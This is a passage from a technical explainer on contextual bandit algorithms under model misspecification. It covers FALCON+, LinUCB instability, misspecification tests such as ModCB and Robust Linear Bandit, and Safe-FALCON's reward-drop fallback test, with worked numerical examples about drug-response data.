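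Krishnamurthy and colleagues connect the two policies with another inequality. Let R(π) be the true average reward of a policy π and let R̂(π) be the model's estimate of it. If the exploration policy p collected the data, then

$$\big|\hat R(\pi)-R(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\;\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p(\pi(x)\mid x)}\right]\times\text{squared error under }p\;}.$$

The expectation is large when π often picks arms that p rarely picks. Suppose π always picks arm 1. In half the contexts p picks arm 1 with probability 1, and in the other half with probability 0.02, so the average of 1/p is (1 + 50)/2 = 25.5. The estimate can be wrong by up to √(25.5 × 0.008) ≈ 0.45. The model's estimate for this policy is 0.89 a round, but the policy earns 0.5, an error of 0.39.

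Inverse gap weighting limits this problem as long as the class is realizable. It gives an arm with predicted gap g a probability p of at least 1/(K + γg), so 1/p grows no faster than γ. The squared error falls like 1/γ², because the algorithm raises γ only as fast as √(K/ξ). The product of 1/p and the squared error therefore falls like 1/γ, so the model's estimates improve even for policies that rely on rare arms.

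With a biased class, the squared error may not fall much below B. 1/p can still grow like γ, so the bound on the product now grows like γ too. The algorithm's estimates become less and less reliable for the policies it has stopped trying. One of these policies may suddenly look like the best, as the policy of always picking arm 1 does in the example.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that, during the safe epochs and the one after, a policy's true regret is at most twice the regret that the model predicts for it, plus 5.15K/γ. The same bound holds with the true and predicted regret exchanged. The proof proceeds epoch by epoch, showing that a model that ranks policies roughly correctly leads to data from which the next model can do the same. Once the bias dominates, a bad ranking can produce data that leads to another bad ranking.

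### Policies that never settle

Bias can also keep a policy from converging. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* defines convergence to mean that, in each context, the probability of choosing each arm approaches the same fixed value in every run of the experiment. FALCON+ appears to violate this in the step-function example, because its policy keeps changing within a run. A policy can also violate it by settling on different values in different runs.

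The paper demonstrates this with two arms and a context that is either −4 or 1, with equal probability. In both contexts, the average reward is 1/2 for the better arm and 1/12 for the worse one. The model for each arm is a line through the origin, so it cannot represent these constant averages. In 2,500 runs of LinUCB, each 10,000 steps long and with each arm given a probability of at least 0.01, the final probability of choosing an arm at −4 clustered around two values. The 2026 revision of *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* reports the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. It does add an explanation, which is that the model and the data reinforce each other in two different ways, and early chance determines which one a run ends up in.

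A short calculation, leaving out the bonus and the 1% minimum, shows both. Suppose the algorithm uses the better arm only at −4 and the worse arm only at 1. Each arm's line must pass through the origin. The better arm's line also passes through 1/2 at −4, so it predicts −1/8 at 1. The worse arm's line passes through 1/12 at 1, so it predicts −1/3 at −4. The model therefore favours the better arm at −4 and the worse arm at 1, the same choices that produced the data. If the algorithm starts with the opposite assignment, the model favours that one instead, because it predicts 1/2 at 1 and −2 at −4 for the better arm, and −1/48 at 1 and 1/12 at −4 for the worse arm.

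| | Arm chosen at −4 | Arm chosen at 1 | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stable pattern | better | worse | 0.21 |
| The other stable pattern | worse | better | 0.21 |
| Best policy | better | better | 0 |

Both patterns earn the same reward, and no pair of lines through the origin can predict a higher reward for the same arm in both contexts. A record of earned rewards would look much the same in every run, even though different runs make opposite choices in each context.

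This matters to researchers who later analyse the data, for example to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between patients. An ordinary regression on one arm's records gives different answers depending on which contexts received that arm, so it does not approach a single correct value. Researchers can remove this bias by inverse probability weighting, which divides each record's contribution by the probability that the algorithm would choose that arm. A record whose arm had a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, to make up for the roughly 99 similar cases in which the algorithm chose another arm.

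The weights correct the estimate on average, but its precision still depends on the policy. In the simulation, the probability of choosing the same arm at −4 can be near 0.99 in one run and near 0.01 in another, so its records there get a weight of about 1 or about 100. Across many runs, the estimates form a mixture of distributions with different spreads instead of a single bell curve. Standard confidence intervals rely on that bell curve. In the paper, the approximation fails clearly under LinUCB but holds when the algorithm picks arms at random.

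The 2026 revision of *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* identifies abrupt decision rules as one source of the instability. LinUCB switches its choice completely when one arm's score overtakes another's, so a small change in the model can change most of the data. A rule whose probabilities change gradually with the predictions weakens that feedback. Inverse gap weighting responds gradually when γ is small, but more abruptly as γ increases.

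## Why can the bias not be read off the prediction errors, and what did the first tests do instead?

The algorithm cannot tell from the prediction errors alone whether a model is failing, because it does not know how much random variation to expect in the rewards. Each round yields a residual, the observed reward minus the prediction. A large bias should make the residuals large, but random variation also does this.

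### Bias and noise give the same residuals

On records that played no part in fitting the model, the average squared residual splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\hat f)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(r-f^*)^2\big].$$

The first term on the right is the model's error, and the second is the reward noise. There is no cross term because the noise averages to zero for every context and arm, whatever the model predicts.

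The new drug in the earlier example cures 40%, 70% and 40% of patients aged 30, 50 and 70, so the best-fitting straight line is flat at 50%. The same line is a perfect fit for a different drug that cures 50% of patients at every age.

| | Drug that cures 40%, 70% and 40% | Drug that cures 50% at every age |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | 0.02 | 0 |
| Reward noise | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Average squared residual | 0.25 | 0.25 |

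The outcome is always 0 or 1 and the prediction is always 0.5, so every residual is either +0.5 or −0.5. Both drugs cure half of all patients, so both signs are equally common. Without the patients' ages, the two drugs' residuals are statistically identical, and data from more patients would not distinguish them. Averaging the absolute residuals also fails, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues note in their 2024 paper. Waiting until the residuals stop shrinking doesn't help either, because the mean squared residual levels off at 0.25 for both drugs.

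The average squared residual is the model's squared error plus the noise variance, so a small value would mean that the model's error is also small. This rarely helps with yes-or-no outcomes, because the noise is usually much larger than the bias that matters.

A doctor who looks at the ages can do better. For the first drug, the average residual among 50-year-olds is +0.2, and for the second it is zero. Averaging works here because many patients are the same age, so the noise in their outcomes cancels out. With full medical histories, hardly any two patients are alike. The doctor would have to group similar patients, and choosing the groups amounts to fitting a second, more flexible model.

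### Data that depends on earlier rewards

An average over a bandit algorithm's records can also hide errors in cases that the algorithm rarely samples, as the step-function example showed.

*Robust Tests in Online Decision-Making* (Kim, Kim and Yang, 2022) shows that when the policy changes every round, the average squared residual reflects a mixture of all past policies, not the current one. It can even fall while the model stays the same. Suppose a model correctly predicts that one treatment cures 50% of patients and another cures 90%, so the outcomes have variances of 0.25 and 0.09. If the algorithm switches from splitting patients evenly to giving 90% of them the better treatment, the average squared residual drops from 0.17 to about 0.11.

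Kim and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each squared residual by the current policy's probability of choosing that arm, divided by the past policy's probability of choosing it. The average then reflects the arms the current policy would choose, but it still includes the noise.

Standard significance tests also assume independent records. Suppose a treatment cures half of all patients, and a doctor gives it to a second patient only if the first recovers. The recovery rate in the doctor's records is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so it averages 0.375. A model that correctly predicts 0.5 would seem too optimistic by 0.125.

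Inverse probability weighting can restore valid tests, but *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* proves this only for policies that converge. Misspecification can stop LinUCB from converging, so tests on data collected with LinUCB may fail when the model is misspecified, which is what they should detect. The paper identifies policies that converge even under misspecification, such as ones that ignore the context.

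FALCON+ partly avoids the problem because its records from a single epoch are independent. The early misspecification tests instead set aside some rounds in which the choice of arm does not depend on earlier rewards.

### Predicting the reward of one more arm

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, consider a simpler problem in which the context never changes. There are N arms, each with d fixed features. If average rewards are linear in the features, the OFUL algorithm, a close relative of LinUCB, has a total regret of order $d\sqrt T$. An algorithm that ignores the features and learns about each arm separately, such as the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), has a regret of order $\sqrt{NT}$. With 20 features and a million arms, these are $20\sqrt T$ and $1{,}000\sqrt T$, so using the features greatly reduces regret if the linear model is right. If it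 is wrong, OFUL can keep losing the same amount every round.

Their algorithm, Robust Linear Bandit, begins with a test:

1. Play each of d + 1 arms k times.
2. Fit a linear model to the results for d of the arms, and use it to compute an interval for the average reward of the remaining arm.
3. Compute a second interval for that arm from its own k results.
4. If the intervals overlap, use OFUL for all remaining rounds. Otherwise, use UCB.

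The test needs the extra arm because a linear model with d coefficients can match any rewards on d arms with independent features, so only another arm can show that the model is wrong. Reward noise affects the width of the intervals but not where they are centred in the long run, so the test needs an upper limit on the noise but not its exact level.

Suppose the arms are doses of a drug and the model is a straight line, which has two coefficients. Doses of 1 and 2 mg cure 40% and 50% of patients, so the line predicts 60% at 3 mg. The true rate at 3 mg is 30%. The table uses ordinary 95% intervals centred on these values, and these intervals are narrower than the paper's.

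| Patients per dose, k | Predicted rate at 3 mg | Measured rate at 3 mg | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.16 to 1.04 | 0.10 to 0.50 | Overlap, so OFUL |
| 400 | 0.49 to 0.71 | 0.25 to 0.35 | No overlap, so UCB |

Ghosh and colleagues bound the probability of each kind of mistake. If the model is truly linear, the chance that the intervals fail to overlap shrinks as k grows. To bound the chance of missing a deviation, they assume that deviations are widespread, meaning that when d arms with independent features are used to predict another arm's reward, the prediction is off by at least l with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of arms. (This β is unrelated to policy-class bias.) The chance of a miss is then at most β plus a term that falls exponentially with k once l exceeds the combined half-widths of the intervals. This requires k/ln k to exceed a constant divided by l², so detecting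 a deviation half as large takes slightly more than four times as many plays.

The test runs only once, so a mistake is permanent. The regret bound therefore multiplies the chance of a miss by the number of remaining rounds. Even a very large k does not remove the β in that term, so the bound grows linearly in T unless β is zero or shrinks with T.

A deviation in a single arm almost always goes undetected. With 1,000 arms and 20 features, a random choice of 21 arms includes the deviant one only 2.1% of the time. A better test would not solve this, because Ghosh and colleagues prove that every algorithm with regret of order $d\sqrt T$ on truly linear problems must fail on some problem in which only one arm deviates. The proof starts with a linear problem that has about $\sqrt T$ bad arms. To keep its regret low, the algorithm can play bad arms only about $d\sqrt T$ times in total, so it plays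 at least one of them only about $d$ times, however long it runs. If that arm were instead the best one, the algorithm would have so little data on it that it would probably behave as before and miss the best arm in nearly every round.

Small deviations also go undetected, because the intervals still overlap. This does less harm, since OFUL keeps its usual regret rate if the deviation is small enough. But neither guarantee covers a deviation large enough to harm OFUL's performance and too small to detect with k plays.

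In simulations with 1,000 arms, 20 features and k = 50, the paper reports error rates of 0.0001 for both kinds of mistake. This is weak evidence, because 1,000 runs are too few to measure such a low rate and the deviations were larger than 2, when rewards ranged from 0 to 1. For a more realistic test, the researchers grouped documents from Yahoo search-ranking data into 500 arms with 50 features. A linear model's predictions were off by 0.15 on average, compared with an average reward of 1.13. At k = 70, the algorithm correctly switched to UCB after 3,570 rounds of testing. At k = 10, the intervals were too wide, and it wrongly chose OFUL.

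Kim and colleagues point out that the method requires the arms' features to stay the same. In most contextual problems the features change with every patient, so the doctor cannot repeat the same case k times. The test also checks for nonlinearity before learning starts, but the safe epoch depends on how the bias compares with the variance, which keeps falling.

### Comparing two model classes

Contexts don't have to repeat if the algorithm compares two model classes on the same records. *Model selection for contextual bandits* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo, 2019) uses a sequence of linear classes in which each contains the one before, for example by adding features. It assumes that at least one of the classes is realizable, and its algorithm, ModCB, looks for the smallest realizable one. (Akshay Krishnamurthy co-wrote this paper; Sanath Kumar Krishnamurthy led the papers on the safe epoch.)

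Let $f_1$ be the best model in a smaller class and $f_2$ the best in a larger one. The average squared residual of each contains the same reward noise, so the noise cancels when one subtracts them:

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-f_1)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(r-f_2)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(f_1-f_2)^2].$$

The right-hand side is called the square loss gap. It is zero if the smaller class is realizable. For the drug that cures 40%, 70% and 40%, a straight line has an average squared residual of 0.25 and a curve with one bend has 0.23, so the gap is 0.02. For the drug that cures 50% at every age, both have 0.25 and the gap is zero.

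ModCB starts with the smallest class. In round t it picks an arm uniformly at random with probability $(K/t)^{1/3}$ and uses only these random rounds to estimate the gap. When the estimate is clearly above zero, it moves to a larger class. Random rounds make the records independent and also help expose errors on arms that would otherwise rarely be picked.

The gap also bounds the difference in reward between the two classes. If the larger class is realizable, its best policy earns at most $\sqrt{4K\times\text{gap}}$ more per round than the best policy that the smaller class can induce.

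### Why √d samples can be enough

One could estimate the gap by fitting both classes and comparing the fitted models. The error of this plug-in estimate is of order d/n, where d is the number of features in the larger class and n is the number of random rounds. With this estimate, ModCB would need as much exploration as if it were learning the larger class, which would defeat the purpose of starting with a small one. Foster and colleagues reduce the error to about √d/n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, estimating the gap to within 0.1 when d = 10,000 then takes about 1,000 random rounds instead of 100,000.

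In the simplest case, the smaller class always predicts zero, and the larger class is linear in d independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The gap is the sum of the squared coefficients of the best linear model. Multiplying a record's list of features x by its reward y gives a list yx, each entry of which is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of one coefficient.

The plug-in estimate averages these lists over all records and then adds up the squared entries. This multiplies every record's list by every other list and by itself. When the lists come from two different records, their noise is independent, so it averages out. When a list is multiplied by itself, its noise is squared, which is always positive, so it cannot average out.

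For example, suppose there are 10,000 features and 1,000 records, and the reward is pure noise, +1 or −1 at random, so the true gap is zero. Each list multiplied by itself gives 10,000. The total of these 1,000 products, divided by n² = 1,000,000, adds 10 to the plug-in estimate, although the total variance of the reward is only 1.

The fix is to leave these products out and average only over pairs of different records. There are about 500,000 pairs, and each pair's product is typically off by √10,000 = 100. These errors largely cancel, so the average is typically off by only 100/√500,000 ≈ 0.14. With n records and d coefficients, the typical error is about √(2d)/n. A thousand records are far too few to learn 10,000 coefficients, but the estimate is accurate because it is of a single number.

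For general features, the estimator must first correct for correlations between them and remove what the smaller class can already explain. Both steps require the features' second moments, which are the average products of every pair of features. Estimating these for d features takes at least on the order of d contexts but no rewards, so ModCB can use every round, not just the random ones. With 10,000 features, the algorithm still needs tens of thousands of rounds or more, but only a small share of them must be random.

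The idea comes from earlier work on regression. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2018) showed that, if the features' correlations are known, about √d records are enough to estimate how much of an outcome's variance the best linear function explains. One of its examples is a study of a few hundred patients and 20,000 genes, which is too small to produce a good predictor of disease but may be large enough to show whether a good one exists.

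Their estimate of the unexplained part still mixes bias with noise. It also has an error of order 1/√n, because the squared rewards fluctuate. With 10,000 features (d) and a million records (n), √d/n is 0.0001 and 1/√n is 0.001. Foster and colleagues estimate the difference between two classes directly, which avoids both the noise and the 1/√n error.

### Diverse features and bias that both classes share

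The √d rate depends on the features being diverse enough. When arms are chosen at random, every weighted combination of the features must vary by at least some minimum amount. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix must be above a positive constant. Two blood pressure readings taken a minute apart come close to violating this, because their difference is almost always near zero and the data contains little information about its effect. If the smallest eigenvalue halves, the part of the error bound that comes from rewards grows by a factor of 4, and the part that comes from estimating the second moments grows by a factor of 16.

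Krishnamurthy and colleagues object that sets of many correlated features may not satisfy the condition, but estimates of this kind seem to need some condition like it. Kong and Valiant prove that without any restriction on the features or the coefficients, a number of records proportional to d may not be enough to distinguish a perfectly linear outcome from pure noise. Foster and colleagues leave open whether some other method of choosing between classes could work without such a condition.

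A more basic limitation is that the gap includes only bias that the larger class can remove. Suppose the doctor compares straight lines in age with a class that also uses the patient's weight, which is unrelated to recovery or age. For the drug that cures 40%, 70% and 40%, the best model in both classes predicts 0.5 at every age, so the gap is zero even though the bias is 0.02. Bias that the two classes share cancels in the subtraction, just as noise does, so ModCB has to assume that one of its classes is realizable.

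The gap can also be positive while bias is still smaller than estimation variance. Suppose two classes have 1,000 and 2,000 features and the gap is 0.001. Ignoring constants, the smaller class's estimation variance after n records is 1,000/n, which stays above 0.001 until n reaches a million. The test can detect a gap of this size after about √2,000/0.001 ≈ 45,000 random rounds, so ModCB may abandon the smaller class while it is still the better choice for prediction.

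The opposite can happen when the larger class is far more complex. If the two classes have 10 and 10,000 features and the gap is the same, the smaller class's crossover comes at 10,000 records, but the test takes about 100,000 random rounds. ModCB tolerates this delay because it does not rely on the smaller class being realizable. Within each class it runs Exp4-IX, which competes with the best policy the class can induce, whether or not the reward model is right. FALCON+ has no such protection, so adding the same test to it could leave a long period without a guarantee.

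ModCB's total regret is of order $T^{2/3}d^{1/3}$, where d is the size of the smallest realizable class. In a simulation with two arms and 1,000 features, of which only the first 10 mattered, ModCB had lower regret than LinUCB using all 1,000. On average it also beat an algorithm given the right number in advance, because it sometimes stayed with fewer than 10 features and learned a nearly optimal policy sooner.

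### Estimating the value of the best policy

Related work estimates the average reward of the best policy, written V*, before there is enough data to find that policy. If a larger class has a clearly higher V* than a smaller one, the smaller class must be misspecified. *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* (2019) introduced such an estimator for problems where each arm has its own linear model. It needs about √d samples for a fixed number of arms, but it requires the contexts to be normally distributed.

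Lee, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits*, extend this to other distributions. V* is the average, over contexts, of the highest true reward, and they approximate "the highest of K numbers" with a polynomial. Each term of the polynomial is a product, so they can estimate it by multiplying different records, as in the pairwise estimator above. In a simulation with 300 features and at most 100 samples, this was much more accurate than fitting a linear model and using its best value as the estimate. But the method is slow to compute, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially as the desired error shrinks.

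They therefore also propose a faster method that estimates an upper bound on V*. It replaces the arms' rewards with normally distributed ones whose pairwise differences have about the same size, and computes the average value of the highest one. Up to constants, the bound is at most √(ln K) times V*.

Lee and colleagues turn this into a misspecification test by constructing an artificial bandit problem in which an arm's reward is the difference between the two classes' best predictions. If the smaller class is realizable, this difference is zero everywhere, and so is the upper bound. A clearly positive estimate is therefore evidence of misspecification. Replacing ModCB's test with this one reduces the growth of its leading regret term in the number of arms $K$ from $K^{1/3}$ to $\sqrt{\ln K}$. For 1,000 arms, these factors are 10 and about 2.6.

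The new test still requires diverse features and a larger class that is realizable. Lee and colleagues prove that without diversity, estimating V* can take on the order of d samples, which makes it no easier than learning the best policy. Foster and colleagues point to a known result that rules out fast estimates for sparse linear classes, where only a few of many features matter and it is unknown which.

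## Can a drop in earned reward reveal the bias?

An algorithm can add up the rewards it has earned, even though it cannot compute its own regret. If the total falls well short of what one of its earlier policies would have earned, a biased reward model is one possible cause. Safe-FALCON, a 2021 algorithm by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, runs FALCON+ and regularly tests whether the total is too low. Because the test doesn't use residuals or a second model class, it needs no condition on the features. Reward noise mostly averages out over many rounds.

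### How Safe-FALCON works

Until a test fails, Safe-FALCON works like FALCON+, except that it doubles its estimate of the error to allow for a bias of unknown size. The exploitation parameter in epoch m is

$$\gamma_m=\sqrt{\frac{K}{8\,\xi_m}},$$

where ξ_m is the estimation variance for the number of records in epoch m − 1.

At the end of each epoch, the algorithm computes a lower confidence bound on the average reward of the exploration policy it has just used:

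$$l'_m=\bar r_m-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m^2/\delta')}{2\,n_m}}.$$

Here $\bar r_m$ is the average reward earned in the epoch and $n_m$ is the number of rounds. The analyst chooses an overall failure probability δ, and δ′ = δ/13. The bound does not use the reward model, so a biased model cannot distort it.

Suppose δ = 0.05, and the doctor's patients had a recovery rate of 0.70 over the 512 rounds of epoch 10 and 0.69 over the 1,024 rounds of epoch 11. The margins are about 0.10 and 0.07, so the lower bounds are 0.60 and 0.62. Epoch 11's policy has the higher bound despite its slightly lower average because it was used for more rounds. The algorithm keeps the highest lower bound so far, written $l_m$, and records which epoch it came from.

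From the second epoch on, the algorithm checks its total reward since the start of the experiment after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on of each epoch, and at the end of the epoch. If the total is below a threshold $L_t$, it stops fitting models and, for every remaining round, uses the past exploration policy with the highest lower bound. This fallback policy keeps the γ of its original epoch, so it keeps trying the other arms at the same rate even though the algorithm no longer learns from the results.

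### The threshold

At round t of epoch m, the threshold is

$$L_t=t\,l_{m-1}-\tau_1-\sqrt{2t\,\ln\frac{\lceil m+\log_2\tau_1\rceil^3}{\delta'}}-20.3\sqrt K\sum_{i=\tau_1+1}^{t}\sqrt{\xi_{m(i)}},$$

where τ₁ is the length of the first epoch and m(i) is the epoch that contains round i. (The paper's formula starts the sum slightly later, but its proof uses this version.)

The first term, $t\,l_{m-1}$, is a cautious estimate of what the best past policy would have earned if the algorithm had used it from the beginning. The other terms allow for shortfalls that can occur without harmful bias.

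The allowance τ₁ covers the first epoch, when the algorithm has no data and could lose up to 1 in every round.

The square root allows for the runs of poor outcomes that even a good policy sometimes has by chance. Checking repeatedly gives the algorithm more chances to mistake such a run for a failure, so the proof gives each check in an epoch a failure probability of δ′ divided by the cube of roughly the epoch's number. An epoch has about as many checks as its number, so the probabilities across all checks and epochs add up to less than δ′.

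The last allowance covers the regret that FALCON+ would have anyway, from exploring and from limited data. By the earlier bound, true regret is at most 5.15K/γ plus twice the predicted regret. The predicted regret is below K/γ, so the true regret is at most 7.15K/γ a round. With Safe-FALCON's γ, K/γ equals √(8Kξ), so this limit is about 20.2√(Kξ), which the paper rounds up to 20.3√(Kξ).

The size of these terms determines how large a drop must be for the test to detect it. The next table shows the threshold at the end of epoch 20, after about a million rounds, assuming two arms, ξ = 10/n, δ = 0.05, a first epoch of two rounds, and a best lower bound of 0.70.

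| Part of the threshold | Total | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the best past policy | 734,000 | 0.70 |
| Allowance for the first epoch | −2 | 0.00 |
| Allowance for bad luck | −5,600 | −0.01 |
| Allowance for exploration and limited data | −317,000 | −0.30 |
| Threshold | 411,000 | 0.39 |

The doctor would get an alarm only if fewer than 39% of all patients so far had recovered, even though an earlier policy cured at least 70%. Almost all of the gap between 39% and 70% comes from the last allowance.

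### Why false alarms are unlikely

The proof shows that the test rarely fires before the end of the epoch after the last safe one. Until then, estimation variance is large enough to cover the bias, so the regret bound used to set the last allowance still holds. The best policy earns at least $l_{m-1}$ a round on average, because no past policy can beat it, so the algorithm's expected total is at least $t\,l_{m-1}$ minus the allowances for the first epoch and for regret. Subtracting the allowance for bad luck gives $L_t$, so the actual total should stay above $L_t$.

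This argument can fail in three ways. A fitted model's error may exceed its bound, a lower confidence bound may be too high, or the rewards may be unusually low. The paper's bounds on these probabilities add up to 7δ′, or about 0.027 when δ = 0.05. (Here δ′ = δ/13, and the other 6δ′ covers unlikely events elsewhere in the regret bound.) If the class is realizable, every epoch is safe, so the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most 7δ′. An alarm is therefore evidence that the class is misspecified, as long as the other assumptions hold.

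The test can end an epoch early because of the rewards observed so far, and the records from that epoch are then no longer an ordinary random sample. Krishnamurthy and colleagues handle this by imagining that all of an epoch's records are drawn at the start and revealed one at a time. The test affects how many records are revealed but not what they contain, and the algorithm fits a model only to data from a completed epoch.

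### Why the fallback policy loses only order √(KB)

Let m* be the last safe epoch. The algorithm sets γ for epoch m* + 1 from the data of epoch m*, for which ξ is at least B. The next epoch has twice as much data, and there ξ is already below B. If doubling the data halves ξ, then ξ was less than 2B in epoch m*. The policy used in epoch m* + 1 therefore has a regret of at most 20.3√(2KB), or about 29√(KB), a round. (The paper gives 20.3√(KB), apparently because its proof uses the ξ from one epoch later than the formula for γ does.)

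The lower confidence bound for this policy is also close to the policy's true average. The gap is at most √(2B) because the paper requires ξ to be at least as large as the error in estimating a simple average from the same number of records.

The algorithm works without knowing which epoch is m* + 1, because its best lower bound never falls. From that epoch on, the bound is at least the optimal reward minus an amount of order √(KB). If the algorithm later falls back on a different policy, that policy has a higher lower bound. All the lower bounds hold at once with high probability, so picking the highest one does not favour a policy that was merely lucky.

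### Why an undetected bias cannot break the bound

If the test keeps passing after bias has overtaken estimation variance, the total reward is still above $L_t$. The largest term in $L_t$ now comes from a lower bound within order √(KB) of the optimal reward, so the algorithm's total regret is at most order √(KB) per round, plus the allowances. A bias that causes more regret than this must push the total reward below $L_t$ and trigger the alarm.

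The remaining risk is that the algorithm does badly between two checks. Because the checks come after rounds 1, 2, 4 and so on, a new policy runs for only one round before its first check. After that, the number of rounds it has run can at most double before the next check. The policy does not change within an epoch, so its regret per round is the same before and after a check, apart from chance. The proof shows that the total regret at the next check is at most about three times the total at the last passed check. If the algorithm checked only at the end of each epoch, a bad policy could run for half of all the rounds so far before the algorithm detected it.

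### The regret bound

Theorem 1 combines these arguments. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret after T rounds is

$$\text{Regret}_T\;\le\;O\Big(\sqrt{KB}\;T\;+\;\sqrt K\sum_{t=\tau_1+1}^{T}\sqrt{\xi_{m(t)}}\Big).$$

The sum is the regret that FALCON+ has when the class is realizable. It grows more slowly than T, so its contribution per round shrinks towards zero. The other term is the regret caused by the bias. It stays at order √(KB) per round however long the algorithm runs. If B = 0, this term disappears and Safe-FALCON matches FALCON+ up to constants.

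For example, take two arms, B = 0.0001 and ξ = 10/n, and leave out all constants.

| Rounds, T | Regret from the bias, √(KB)·T | Regret from limited data | Bias term per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 140 | 890 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 14,000 | 8,900 | 0.014 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,400,000 | 89,000 | 0.014 |

Without the test, the corresponding bias term for FALCON+ is B√(K/ξ) per round, which is about 0.045 at a million rounds and 0.45 at a hundred million. The test keeps that term from growing, without needing an estimate of B. The earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm of this kind can improve on order √(KB) in general.

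The theorem describes the worst case, and many biased models do better. In *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2026) identify conditions on both the problem and the model class under which optimal learning remains possible even if the reward model is badly wrong. In the step-function example, β is zero even though √(KB) is about 0.35.

### The simulation

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran Safe-FALCON 50 times on the step-function example. Safe-FALCON detected the problem some time after epoch 12, and its average regret was flat from then on.

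The flatness is expected, because a fixed policy in a fixed environment has the same expected regret in every epoch. The level of regret depends on which policy the algorithm kept. In this example, FALCON+ had found nearly optimal policies in some epochs before the alarm, such as epochs 8 and 10, so the fallback rule probably had good policies to choose from.

The test detected the bias long after the crossover, the point where the bias becomes the larger part of the error. The paper's Appendix D sets ξ to the 1 − δ quantile of a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, divided by n, which is about 6/n at δ = 0.05. The bias is 0.0625, so the last safe epoch would be epoch 6 in the simulation's numbering, which has 64 records. With the theory's stricter failure probabilities, it would be epoch 8. The test did not detect the bias until epoch 13, which begins at round 8,192.

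Appendix D does not give the value of δ or specify whether the simulation kept the factor 20.3. The typical failure in this example is a switch from the optimal policy to always picking arm 1, which lowers the average reward from 0.75 to 0.5. With that factor and δ = 0.05, the allowance would still be about 1.1 a round in epoch 13 and would not fall below the 0.25 drop until epoch 18. If the alarms came much earlier than that, the simulation must have used a smaller factor, and the theorem's protection against false alarms would not apply.

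The simulation also broke the theorem's assumption that every reward lies between 0 and 1, because it added normal noise with a variance of 1. A valid lower confidence bound for such rewards would need a margin about twice as wide as the one in the formula. The simulation is therefore evidence that the idea can work on one simple problem, but it provides little evidence about how often the test would trigger at the wrong time on other problems.

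### How long the test stays silent

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average reward cannot fall by more than 1. An allowance above 1 a round therefore makes an alarm impossible. The term 20.3√(Kξ) is below 1 only if ξ is under about 0.0012 with two arms, or about 0.00024 with ten.

The next table again uses two arms and ξ = 10/n. Its last column shows the allowance averaged over all rounds so far, which is the relevant quantity for a test on total reward.

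| Epoch | Last round | Allowance per round in this epoch | Average allowance since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16,384 | 1.42 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| 22 | 4,194,304 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

In the running example with B = 0.01, the algorithm loses its guarantee at round 2,049, but the test on total reward cannot alert the doctor before epoch 17, which begins at round 65,537.

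This is consistent with the theorem, because the regret bound is also above 1 a round during that time and is therefore uninformative. But this means the guarantee is useful only for small biases. With two arms, the fallback policy's guaranteed loss is below 1 only if B is less than about 0.001, which means that predictions are typically off by no more than about 0.03. The algorithm may still work well for larger biases, but the theorem does not show that it does.

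An analyst could replace 20.3 with a smaller number chosen by simulation. The factor comes from a chain of worst-case inequalities, so actual regret in the safe epochs is probably far below the allowance. A smaller factor would trigger alarms earlier, but the analyst would have to check the false-alarm rate for each application.

### Testing one epoch at a time

The total has a further drawback, which is that slack from the early epochs carries over into the later ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest also testing the average reward within the current epoch. That test fails if the average is below

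$$l_{m-1}-20.3\sqrt{K\xi_m}-\sqrt{\frac{2}{s}\ln\frac{\lceil m+\log_2\tau_1\rceil^3}{\delta'}},$$

where s is the number of rounds so far in the epoch. The same argument as before shows that false alarms are unlikely, so Theorem 1 still holds with both tests in place.

Testing the epoch's own average detects much smaller drops. Suppose again that the best lower bound is 0.70, and that patients recovered at that rate in every round before epoch 20. By the end of epoch 20, the test on total reward would fire only if the recovery rate during that epoch had fallen below about 0.09, whereas the test on the epoch's own average would fire at any rate below about 0.51.

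Even so, it needs a lot of data. Under these assumptions, the test on one epoch could not detect a fall of 0.25 until epoch 20, which begins after about half a million rounds. The test on total reward could not detect it until epoch 23, which ends after more than eight million rounds. A digital health trial with a few thousand decisions would never reach either point.

### The need to know ξ

Both γ and the threshold depend on ξ, so the analyst has to know how quickly the regression procedure learns. Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because many statistical error bounds have the right form. But these bounds usually contain constants, and the threshold depends on their exact size.

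If the analyst's ξ is too large, the test triggers later. Multiplying ξ by 4 doubles the last allowance, and with ξ proportional to 1/n, offsetting this takes four times as much data. If ξ is too small, the allowance may no longer cover the regret that limited data causes. The algorithm could then treat an error that more data would have removed as a flaw in the model class.

The paper's simulation shows how easily the constant can be set wrong. It uses two degrees of freedom, which match the two coefficients of one straight line, but the algorithm fits a separate line for each of two arms. That suggests four degrees of freedom, which would raise ξ from about 6/n to 9.5/n at δ = 0.05. The calculation also relies on knowing that the noise has a variance of 1, and a doctor would not know the variance for real patients. An upper limit on the noise is enough, but it makes ξ larger.

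Krishnamurthy and colleagues keep this requirement in 2023 and again in their 2024 paper.

### Changes that look like bias

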